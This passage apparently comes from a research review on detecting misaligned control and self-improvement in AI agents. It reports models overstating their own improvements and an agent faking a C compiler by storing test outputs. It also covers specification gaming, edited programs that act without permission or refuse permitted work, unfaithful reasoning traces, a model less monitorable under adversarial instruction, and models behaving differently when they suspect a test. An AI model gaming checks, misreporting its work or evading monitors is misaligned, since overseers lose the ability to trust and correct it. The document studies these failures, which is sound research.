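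The values that the models wrote into their prompts changed less than the rest of the text. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in at least five of every model's nine runs, and they were already in the first prompt. None of the models adopted a value that favoured deception, power-seeking or harm. However, in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core groups of value words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) appeared in one version and was missing from a later one. One Claude run ended with an eight-word prompt that had lost its terms for helpfulness and uncertainty. Because training still shapes a model's answers, such an omission may not change how the model behaves, and a prompt that still mentions honesty doesn't guarantee an honest model.

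Stroganov also checked whether the changes made in improvement mode were real improvements. For each change in a sample, he took a question the model had used to test its draft and generated one answer under the old prompt and another under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and Stroganov counted a verdict only if the model chose the same answer both times.

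| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had reported progress throughout and described its fiftieth prompt as a "remarkable evolution". But it had kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives and headings, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". In the audit, none of GPT-4o's 20 changes produced an answer that it could consistently identify as better.

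This doesn't prove the old and new answers were equally good. A judge that chose at random would pick the same answer both times in about half the comparisons. GPT-4o never did, so it must have been choosing by position, and it might have missed a small improvement. A second judge, GPT-4o without a self-written prompt, had the same weakness. Human judges or a different model would have been a better test. The audit found no evidence for the improvements GPT-4o claimed and suggests that GPT-4o was a poor judge of its own changes.

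The Claude models' results are also less impressive than they look, because most of their wins came from the first change, when they replaced an empty prompt. Of their six later changes, two made them better, two made them worse, and two had no consistent verdict. GPT-5.1 often made itself worse by its own standard, as its prompts grew longer and its answers more verbose.

None of the models accounted for the possibility that a single test conversation might be misleading. A model that keeps whichever version looks better in one conversation will keep about half of the changes that make no difference. GPT-4o's evaluator accepted 96% of its drafts, so GPT-4o had no reliable sign that it was time to stop.

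This doesn't clearly fit the definition of meta-level misalignment, because the models chose their own goals and had no separate base objective to depart from. The study also measured prompts rather than behavior. Even the audit only compared how well the models' own test questions, mostly routine requests, were answered. It didn't test whether a model with a rewritten prompt would deceive a user, ignore a restriction or misuse a tool.

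### How unsafe versions survive

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, measured the conduct of small programs that had to check permissions before acting. They started with a correct program, the founder. In each round, a language model produced two new versions of the current program, edited to make it more efficient or easier to maintain. Tests then determined whether either version should replace it. The language model stayed the same throughout, so only the program evolved. Separate records showed whether the program had done anything without permission and whether it had completed the work it was allowed to do, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

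Suppose the original version of a system checks for permission before every action. To save time, an edited version stores the answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. The edited version passes all the tests. Later, the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone higher in the chain of delegation can withdraw without changing the token. The edited version then keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, whereas the slower original would stop.

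The researchers introduced changes of this kind partway through 72 runs. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The result depended heavily on which shortcuts the editor had taken, and the tests available at the start could not distinguish dangerous shortcuts from harmless ones.

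Outdated scores kept some unsafe programs in use. In another set of 48 runs, the system chose from an archive of past versions. When it relied on scores stored before the permission rules changed, it was still choosing an unsafe program after 100 rounds in 22 runs, although all 22 archives contained a correct alternative. When Zhang and colleagues instead updated the scores and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the original tests, but new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in three of them.

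The choice of which programs to retest also mattered. Retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left as many unsafe programs in operation as before. Retesting the programs chosen to run removed from operation all the unsafe ones that the original tests could detect, even when the system was still editing an unsafe program.

A different rule let failures survive although the system knew about them. If $A_g$ is the set of programs that pass the current tests in round $g$, the rule for choosing the next program $w_g$ is

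$$w_g=\begin{cases}\text{the best program in }A_g & \text{if any program passes,}\\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none passes.}\end{cases}$$

The second line keeps the current program running even if it has just failed. The researchers compared this rule with one that returns to the founder, using the same failed programs and proposed repairs. In all 14 cases where the current program and both repairs failed, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the founder restored safety.

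Both problems came from how programs were selected, but only the second looks like a divergent objective. The archive rule had been using outdated scores, and it chose correct programs once the scores were updated. The other rule had accurate test results and kept the unsafe program anyway. In effect, it prioritized keeping something running over staying within the permissions. That rule was only a line of code that someone wrote for convenience, and replacing it solved the problem.

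Recovery also depended on which program the editor tried to repair. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of edits to the current version, compared with only one when the editor worked from the founder. The founder was probably easier to repair because it already contained the full permission check. Its advantage was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while one of the other editors repaired its programs equally well from either starting point.

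The safest general policy was to run a past version that passed the current tests, or to pause if none did. In the main experiment, the final programs under this policy were fully correct and used over 43% fewer computing resources than the founder, not counting those used for testing. Full testing from the start did equally well. Pausing matters because the founder may also become unsafe when the rules change.

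A system that ends up with a correct program may still have been unsafe along the way. In one group of runs, every program edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up correct, but some earlier versions had acted without permission. The experiments also began with a correct founding program, a clear definition of permission and reliable tests. Developers of a more general agent may have none of these.

### How the score can rise while performance falls

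Even up-to-date tests can miss a steady decline. Moser and colleagues prove this with an example in which every accepted change raises the benchmark score and lowers the true score. This can happen even when the scoring has no mistakes and no program tries to fool the evaluator.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and allows one minute for each. The benchmark score counts the tasks an agent solves within the minute, while the true score counts the tasks it would solve with unlimited time. The original agent solves all ten but takes just over a minute on each, so its benchmark score is 0 and its true score is 10.

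The first change makes the agent solve one task quickly and fail another that it used to solve slowly. The benchmark score rises from 0 to 1, while the true score falls from 10 to 9. The new failure doesn't lower the benchmark score because the benchmark already counted the slow task as unsolved. The same trade can happen four more times.

| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Benchmark score | True score |
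|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In general, if there are $n$ tasks, version $i$ solves $i$ of them quickly and $n-2i$ slowly, and fails the other $i$. Its scores are therefore

$$\text{benchmark}=i,\qquad \text{true}=i+(n-2i)=n-i.$$

Each change raises the benchmark score by one and lowers the second score by one. An evaluator that judges changes only by whether they raise the benchmark score will accept them all.

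The example shows that such a decline can happen, but not how often it does. It also depends on slow answers being as good as fast ones. If users needed an answer within a minute, the benchmark score would be the right measure and every change would be an improvement.

This kind of decline also has a limit. Any task that an agent solves within a minute also counts towards the true score, so the true score can never fall below the benchmark score. By version 5, the two are equal and the benchmark counts every remaining success. The limit doesn't apply when a benchmark can count failures as successes, as it did when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers, so an agent can then get a perfect score without solving any tasks.

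Moser and colleagues suggest a short time limit for routine tests, with occasional repeats using a longer one. With a two-minute limit, the original agent would score 10 and version 1 would score 9, so the decline would show up at once. This works only for losses that more time would reveal. A longer test of the repair agent would not expose an unauthorised action if none of the tasks involved permissions.

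### Letting the evaluator evolve

Some work has no benchmark. For example, nobody can score a new scientific paper automatically, but there are records of which past papers human reviewers accepted. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) use such records to improve the evaluator alongside the system it evaluates. The name refers to the biological idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

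An evaluator that could change at any time might become more lenient, much as the models that marked their own work in training could raise their reward by agreeing with themselves. Iacob and colleagues therefore divide the search into periods. During each period, one fixed AI reviewer judges all the papers that the AI writers produce. Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on the anchor, a separate set of papers with known human decisions. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it scores higher on the anchor, so leniency toward the AI writers gives it no advantage.

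After a reviewer is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, so it doesn't compare writers by two different standards. It keeps scores that came directly from fixed tests. Refreshing outdated scores in the permission experiments was the same precaution.

Because the anchor contains a limited number of examples, its scores are only estimates. If each estimate is within $\eta$ of a reviewer's exact score $Q$, and the new reviewer has the highest estimate, then

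$$Q(\text{new})\ge Q(\text{old})-2\eta.$$

The new reviewer's exact score can be up to $2\eta$ below the old one's, because the new reviewer's estimate may be too high by $\eta$ and the old one's too low by $\eta$. For example, if the old reviewer's exact score is 80% and the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, the new reviewer's exact score is at least 76%.

The method also helped where tests were available. On DeepSWE, a demanding coding benchmark, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. The best resulting agent solved 82.1% of the tasks it had not seen, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. Because the benchmark's tests still measured the agents' performance, this is fairly good evidence that an evolving evaluator can guide a search without diverting it from its intended goal.

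The evidence on scientific papers is weaker. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the best evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the papers from the search with a fixed evaluator. All four, including those from other systems, accepted more of the evolved writer's papers, so the writer hadn't just adapted to one reviewer. But no human reviewed the papers, and AI reviewers may share blind spots.

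One such blind spot was a preference for papers written by AI. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers by people. Iacob and colleagues then collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers, and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

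Similar acceptance rates don't establish that the reviewer is fair. A fair reviewer would accept fewer of the AI-written papers if they were worse on average, and more if they were better. The extra reward also treats accepting any paper in the collection as a mistake, even though some may have deserved acceptance. It corrects one proxy with another, and no one can tell whether the correction went too far without knowing how good the papers are.

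### When the anchor is a proxy

The anchor is also a stand-in for what the designers want. Human decisions on papers stand in for scientific quality, tests stand in for working software, and past decisions on code changes stand in for good code. The rule for replacing evaluators keeps them from drifting far from the anchor, but it can't bring them closer to the real objective than the anchor allows.

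Suppose the anchor contains 100 papers, and the human decisions were right about 80 of them. A reviewer that judged quality perfectly would agree with the anchor on only those 80. A reviewer that shared half of the humans' mistakes would agree on 90, so the system would promote it over the perfect one, although it would be right about only 90 papers. A reviewer that reproduced every mistake would agree on all 100 and replace both, although it would be right about only 80.

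An imperfect anchor is still useful at first. A reviewer that is right about 60 papers will probably improve as it learns to match the human decisions. Once reviewers are about as good as the anchor, further gains may come from copying its mistakes. The writers make this problem worse, because selection favours papers that benefit from those mistakes. If human reviewers were too impressed by long lists of experiments, the AI reviewers could learn the same preference and the writers could learn to include them.

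The anchor also stays fixed while the work changes. Human decisions about human-written papers may be a poor guide to the unusual papers that an evolving AI writer produces. The collection of previously accepted AI papers helps, but only by assuming that all of them should have been rejected. The permission experiments show that a software test can become outdated when the rules change. If the anchor consisted of the old tests, replacing the evaluator and deleting its scores wouldn't expose the unsafe program, because the system would choose each new evaluator by its agreement with those tests. Someone outside the loop would have to notice the rule change and update the anchor.

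## Which behavioural tests could detect a diverging meta level?

Unlike most ordinary benchmarks, the most useful behavioural tests either keep a system's task skills fixed and change how it directs them, or change how much a step of reasoning is worth and check whether the system responds.

A good benchmark score doesn't show that a controller has the intended objective, because controllers with different objectives often make the same choices. Suppose a repair agent stops as soon as the visible tests pass, whether or not the program works. If a benchmark's visible tests are thorough, this agent will stop at the right time on every task. Its score will differ from a well-directed agent's only on tasks where the visible tests are poor.

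A bad score doesn't locate the fault either. An agent that fails may never have found a correct answer, or it may have found one and submitted something else. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separate the two by grading the answers an agent produces along the way. If $\mathcal{C}$ means that a run contains a correct answer and $\mathcal{S}$ that the agent submits one, then

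$$\Pr(\mathcal{S})=\Pr(\mathcal{C})\,\Pr(\mathcal{S}\mid\mathcal{C}).$$

The two factors are called coverage, which is how often the agent finds a correct answer, and selection, which is how often it submits a correct answer it has found. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time might find a correct answer in 40% of runs and always submit it, or find one in 80% of runs and submit it in half of those. Poor selection suggests a problem at the meta level, but poor coverage could come from either level, because the controller also decides which approaches to try.

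### The same workers under different controllers

The remedy is to hold the object-level solver fixed and vary the controller. Dahal and colleagues at Meta built two agents with the same workers but different controllers. Each worker was either a single call to a language model or a coding agent. In one agent, the controller read the whole history of the run and chose the next action in a single call. In the other, it kept a short account of progress and worked in stages, first updating the account, then proposing next steps, weighing them against the remaining budget, and instructing the workers. The controller's calls counted towards the budget.

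The comparison covered four benchmarks and three models. At the largest budgets, the staged controller scored higher in all 12 combinations, by about 4 points on average. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of hard proof problems, it raised coverage by 20 percentage points. Both controllers used the same workers, so the simpler controller caused at least some of the failures to find a proof.

The staged controller also judged the proofs better than the workers did. Given one correct and one incorrect proof, the workers gave the correct one a higher confidence rating 55% of the time, close to chance, while the controller's verdicts favoured it 88% of the time. This measure could help separate ignorance from misalignment, because a controller that can't recognise a correct proof will submit flawed ones whatever its objective. If it recognises a correct proof and still submits a flawed one, its choice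 needs another explanation.

A better result under a new controller doesn't show that the old one had the wrong objective, since the old one may only have been less skilled. Nor does it show that the old one stopped too soon, because whether the gain justifies the extra calls depends on the user. On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct a program from its documentation and behaviour, the simpler controller with GPT-5.5 used about 18% of its 1,200 calls and scored 63.7%. The staged controller scored 71.5% but used at least 850 more calls per problem. The ranking also depended on the call limit. With Opus 4.8, the staged controller was 6.1 points behind at 400 calls and 1.9 points ahead at 1,200.

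### How much could a better controller gain?

Changing the controller can improve results only if the task leaves room for improvement. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues measure this room with the metareasoning gap,

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{expected cost of following the initial plan}}{\text{expected cost under optimal metareasoning}}.$$

If the gap is 1, no controller can do better than acting immediately on the initial plan, so the task can expose a controller that thinks too much but not one that thinks too little. If the gap is large, a controller that never improves the plan will do badly.

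Nobody can compute the denominator of the ratio for a realistic problem, so Lin and colleagues replace it with the cost of the best plan when thinking is free. Thinking can only add to that cost, so the resulting ratio is an upper bound on the gap. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent crosses a windy grid to reach a goal. The initial plan costs 1,089 on average and the best plan 103.9, so the gap is at most 10.5. In another, the costs are 119.4 and 66, so the gap is at most 1.8.

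The gap describes the task, not the controller, and it can be misleading even about the task. In two of the worlds, the wind moves the agent while it thinks. Lin and colleagues' controllers had little advantage in the one with a bound of 3.8, because a few moments of thought could leave the agent somewhere hard to escape. They did much better in the one with a bound of 1.8, where extra winds gave the agent ways to recover. The bound compares costs only from the starting position, and there was more room for improvement elsewhere on the grid.

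The gap therefore helps an experimenter choose tasks. To judge a controller, the experimenter still has to compare it with others that direct the same planner. Lin and colleagues compared theirs with controllers that thought for a fixed number of cycles or at random. In the first windy world, their controller beat even the best-tuned of these, but none of the comparisons showed what a controller was selecting for.

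### Reading an objective from choices

An experimenter can learn more about a controller's objective by changing the stakes. In the earlier example, option A is worth 0.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and a test that reveals B's value lowers the payoff by 0.1. Now multiply the payoffs of both options by $s$ and leave the deduction for the test at 0.1. (If the deduction grew too, the best choice would never change.)

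The test now adds $0.25s$ to the expected payoff, so a faithful controller runs it when $0.25s>0.1$, or $s>0.4$. A controller that counts the cost as 0.3 instead of 0.1 runs it only when $s>1.2$. The test provides one bit of information whatever the stakes, so the choice of a controller rewarded per bit does not depend on $s$.

| Controller | $s=0.2$ | $s=0.8$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Skips the test | Buys it | Buys it |
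| Weighs the cost at 0.3 | Skips the test | Skips the test | Buys it |
| Paid per bit | Buys it | Buys it | Buys it |

All three controllers behave identically when $s$ is 2, so no number of high-stakes tasks would distinguish them. Low-stakes tasks reveal the controller rewarded per bit, but only tasks with stakes between 0.4 and 1.2 reveal the one that exaggerates the cost.

People seem to do reasonably well on such tests. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) reports that people quickly adapt how much they plan to the cost and benefit of planning, apparently by learning from experience.

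The inference is less secure than the table suggests, because the switching point depends only on the ratio between the cost a controller assigns to the test and the benefit it expects. Suppose a controller weighs the cost correctly at 0.1 but believes that B has only a one-in-six chance of being worth 1. It then expects the test to add about $0.083s$, so it also waits until $s$ exceeds 1.2, even though its objective is right and only its belief is wrong. To distinguish a false belief from a wrong objective, the experimenter can remove the test and offer B against a certain payment. An agent that thinks B's chances are even will take B over any payment below $0.5s$, while the mistaken agent will take it only over payments below about $0.17s$.

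Failure to respond to the stakes is ambiguous too, because the controller may be rewarded per bit of information or may follow a fixed rule such as "always run the test". Offering it the suit of a face-down card for the same deduction would help distinguish the two, since a controller rewarded per bit should accept that offer as well.

Tasks with several steps add another complication. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) analyses agents that choose which tools to acquire, and shows that knowing whether an agent already has enough tools doesn't determine whether it should stop. Suppose two agents have the same objective and are equally likely to have every tool they need. The first should continue if its next tool takes few resources to acquire and will probably complete the set, while the second should stop if its next tool takes many resources and is probably useless. An experimenter who ignored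 these differences between the tools would wrongly infer that the agents had different objectives.

### Watching the steps

Final choices don't show most of what a controller does. Psychologists who study planning have the same problem. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* notes that, with early mathematical models of people's decisions, conflicting accounts sometimes fitted the same data equally well. Asking people how they planned doesn't solve the problem, because their reports can be incomplete or wrong.

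*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) made people's planning steps visible by charging for them. Participants moved a spider through a web in which each location hid a gain or a loss of up to $48. They could uncover any location for $1 before choosing a route. Each click therefore recorded one step of planning, and when participants stopped clicking, that recorded their decision to stop planning.

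Jain and colleagues examined such click sequences by hand and described 79 strategies, such as looking only at the nearest locations, or checking the final destinations until a very good one appears. They represented each strategy by weights on 51 features of a possible click. One feature, the avoidance of mental effort, favours acting over further planning. Their program infers the most probable sequence of strategies from a person's clicks, assuming that people tend to repeat the strategy they used last.

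In simulations where the true strategy was known, the program identified it on 80% of trials and its general type on 92%. Real people are harder to classify because, unlike the simulated ones, they may use strategies that aren't on the program's list. Their behaviour would then either look random or be assigned to the nearest match. The method also identifies how someone plans but not what objective they are pursuing, and two objectives may produce the same strategy.

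This kind of test can still detect changes that a score might hide. In one experiment, participants who received feedback on their planning steps used the best strategy on 58% of trials, compared with 31% for those who received no feedback and 24% for those who received feedback on the moves they finally chose. At least in this task, correcting people's actions didn't teach them to direct their planning well.

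Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, address a different confusion, between an agent with an odd goal and one that planned too briefly to reach an ordinary goal. Their model infers the goal and the amount of computation together. They used it to infer people's destinations from their routes and their meaning from their utterances, and to predict chess players' next moves. It did at least as well on all three tasks as models that treat mistakes as random noise, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill. But a budget is only an amount of computation, so it doesn't show whether a player stopped because more thought wasn't worthwhile or for some other reason.

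No published study seems to infer a language model's cost of computation in this way. Coding agents would be natural subjects, because their logs record every file they open and every test they run. An experimenter could charge for each test run, vary the charge, and look for the point at which the agent stops testing.

The amount of hidden reasoning may be less informative, since models may not adjust it much. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of two models barely changed how long they reasoned about arithmetic and had only a modest effect on most other tasks. It suggests that the setting works mainly as an upper limit, while training largely determines how much a model thinks about each item. If so, a model might ignore the stakes in a payoff-scaling test out of fixed habit.

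### Visible tests and hidden ones

Another kind of test compares the checks an agent can see with the specification it should meet. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks for this purpose, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, which the specification also requires. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden one that it can join them, group the result and filter the groups. The measure is

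$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the shares of visible and hidden tests that the program passes. For each task, a reference program passes both sets, so a gap of zero is possible.

The design separates an inner agent, which writes the code, from an outer loop, which selects the version to develop further. Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with six other models. They combined these with three outer loops: one that explores a tree of versions, one that keeps revising the latest version, and one that revises in sequence but retains the best version so far.

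Almost every combination passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Changing the outer loop had no consistent effect. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three loops, while Codex did best on the hidden tests with the tree search and OpenCode did worst with it.

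One run shows how an outer loop can select for the wrong thing. The task was to write a C compiler. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In another, Codex, the inner agent, used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs of the visible tests and stored them in a table of 2,900 lines. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer loop, a tree search, discarded the real compiler and chose the fake one because it ranked versions by their visible score.

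Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but that term is too broad, because an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together lacks skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if lack of skill were a large part of the problem.

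Another of their experiments helps separate the causes. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together but hadn't done so until the visible tests required it. This looks like selection for the visible tests, though failed tests also help an agent find its mistakes. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests the work was too hard for the agent.

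A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also arise because the visible tests are incomplete. Zhao and colleagues ran their hidden tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a test suite of valid programs.

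### Running the same system with and without reflection

Paired runs test one meta-level process at a time by giving the same system the same tasks with and without that process. Zhao and colleagues did this for reflection in an earlier study, which they include as an appendix to SpecBench. Three models spent 100 steps improving code for graphics processors or solutions to algorithm problems. In some runs, the agent periodically reviewed its own history for signs that it was exploiting the public score, and any warning was added to its later prompts. The table gives the share of runs in which the public score improved but a more realistic private score did not.

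| When the agent reviewed its history | Graphics code | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score apparently helped with the graphics code but made results worse on the algorithm problems. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since reviewing 15% of steps seemed to help while reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain. There were also only ten algorithm problems, so a few of them could have shifted the result a good deal. The measure also counts some honest failures, such as code that runs faster in isolation but doesn't speed up the larger program.

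Comparing two reasoning settings may not be enough to show whether reasoning makes a behaviour more or less common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploited flaws in their tasks. All six models exploited flaws more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. But the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. Someone who compared only "off" with "low" would have concluded that reasoning makes those models exploit flaws less, while someone who compared only "low" with "high" would have concluded the opposite. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also varied only the thinking setting, using 285 prompts about whether to put protecting someone ahead of weighing the physical consequences. With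 more thinking, several models gave protection less priority, but the pattern was not consistent across all the models.

The same design would work for memory. Two copies of the repair agent could do the same 200 jobs in the same order, one keeping its notes and the other starting each job with none. Both would then repair the same 50 new programs. If only the agent with notes skipped the slow tests, the experimenter could copy its notes into a fresh agent. If that agent skipped them too, the notes would be the cause. Giving a third copy equally long but irrelevant notes would show whether the extra text alone produced the change. For self-editing, the experimenter could freeze one copy's instructions, let the other edit its own, and then reverse the edits one at a time. Each condition needs several runs, because two runs of the same agent also differ by chance.

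### Rare triggers and recognised tests

All these tests can miss a divergence that appears only in rare situations. If an agent reaches a harmful conclusion once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will reveal nothing. An experimenter would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agent that does a million tasks would reach it about 100 times. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the agent's real tasks. If the trigger is a memory file that has grown for a year, tests with a short file will not reveal it, however many are run.

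A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in all of them, but goes wrong in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. The tests will show a failure rate of 2%, one-fifth of the rate in use. This could happen without any plan to deceive if the model has learned that tidy problems with stated payoffs call for textbook answers.

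The payoff-scaling test is particularly easy to recognise because it looks like an exercise. An experimenter could disguise it by varying the stakes of ordinary work, for instance by putting the same fault in a hobby script and in a payment system. The agent should test its repair to the payment system more. But the disguise also changes other things, such as what the agent believes about the user and the code, which brings back the confounds that the simple version removed. Hidden tests such as SpecBench's are harder to pass with a program that only looks correct. A model could still make the effort to write a working program only when it suspected a test.

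Finally, experimenters rarely know the correct amount of thought. They can calculate it in the example with A and B, but in real work it depends on the task, the user and the deadline. *Late but Valuable* (2026) studied how deadlines change the measured value of a model's reasoning. It found that the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. If low effort gave the right answer 88% of the time and high effort 95%, low effort would deliver more right answers within ten seconds (about 88% against 87%), but high effort would deliver more without a deadline. A controller that always chose high effort would therefore look faithful in a test without a deadline and wasteful in a test with a ten-second one.

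Experimenters can fall back on bounded optimality and compare a controller with the best alternative they can find for the same solver, deadline and penalties for computation. If no alternative does better, the controller may be close to optimal, or all the controllers they tried may share a fault.

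## What can reasoning traces, self-reports and internal activity show?

Reasoning traces, self-reports and internal activity can help explain why a system made a meta-level choice, but finding nothing suspicious in them is weak evidence that the meta level is aligned. Suppose the repair agent submits a half-finished patch because training penalised long runs. Tests of its choices may be consistent with several explanations, but its reasoning trace might include a remark that the run is getting long. If a user asks why it stopped, it might give the same reason. A researcher who can read the network's activity might find that something tracking the length of the run led the agent to submit.

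### Does the trace contain the real reason?

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to inspect, so researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. In the most common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

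Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. They also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

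The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A second study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for keywords separately in the trace and in the final answer. In 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, a keyword appeared in 88% of the traces but in 33% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, a keyword appeared in 93% of the traces and in none of the answers.

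The 88% probably overstates how often the traces gave the real reason, because a model can mention a professor in its trace without acknowledging that the professor's opinion determined its answer. Only 2.4% of the cases with a professor hint had no mention of it anywhere, according to the keyword search. When a language model judged the full traces in the earlier study, it found an acknowledgement in only 53.9% of such cases. The keyword study may also wrongly count some models as failing to report an influence, since a model might have given the same wrong answer without the hint.

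The repair agent's trace raises the same difficulty. If the agent remarks that the run is getting long, that is evidence that it registered the length, but it may have stopped for another reason.

A hint is also easier to mention than a meta-objective, because the model can read the hint in the prompt, while a tendency that training has built into the weights has no text the model can quote. A result from Chen and colleagues, summarised by Young, suggests that this difference matters. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

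An experimenter could bring the test closer to the meta level by telling the repair agent, in half of its runs, that a manager will see how long each run took. If the agent stops earlier in those runs, a faithful trace should mention the manager. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks even without hints. For instance, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments. Thinking models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

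### Monitoring an unfaithful trace

A trace can be useful without being faithful. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to detect the behaviour they are looking for. If the agent writes that it will leave the slow tests as future work, a monitor can flag the run, even if that sentence didn't influence the decision.

Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

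OpenAI says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags came partly from reading chains of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less, not because it behaves better.

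Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass internal activity through the same layers more than once. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

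### Asking the model

The simplest alternative is to ask the agent. When users asked, Redwood Research's agents often admitted that they hadn't finished a task, which the users could check by looking at the work. But when an agent explains *why* it stopped, it may only be guessing from its own log, as an outsider would.

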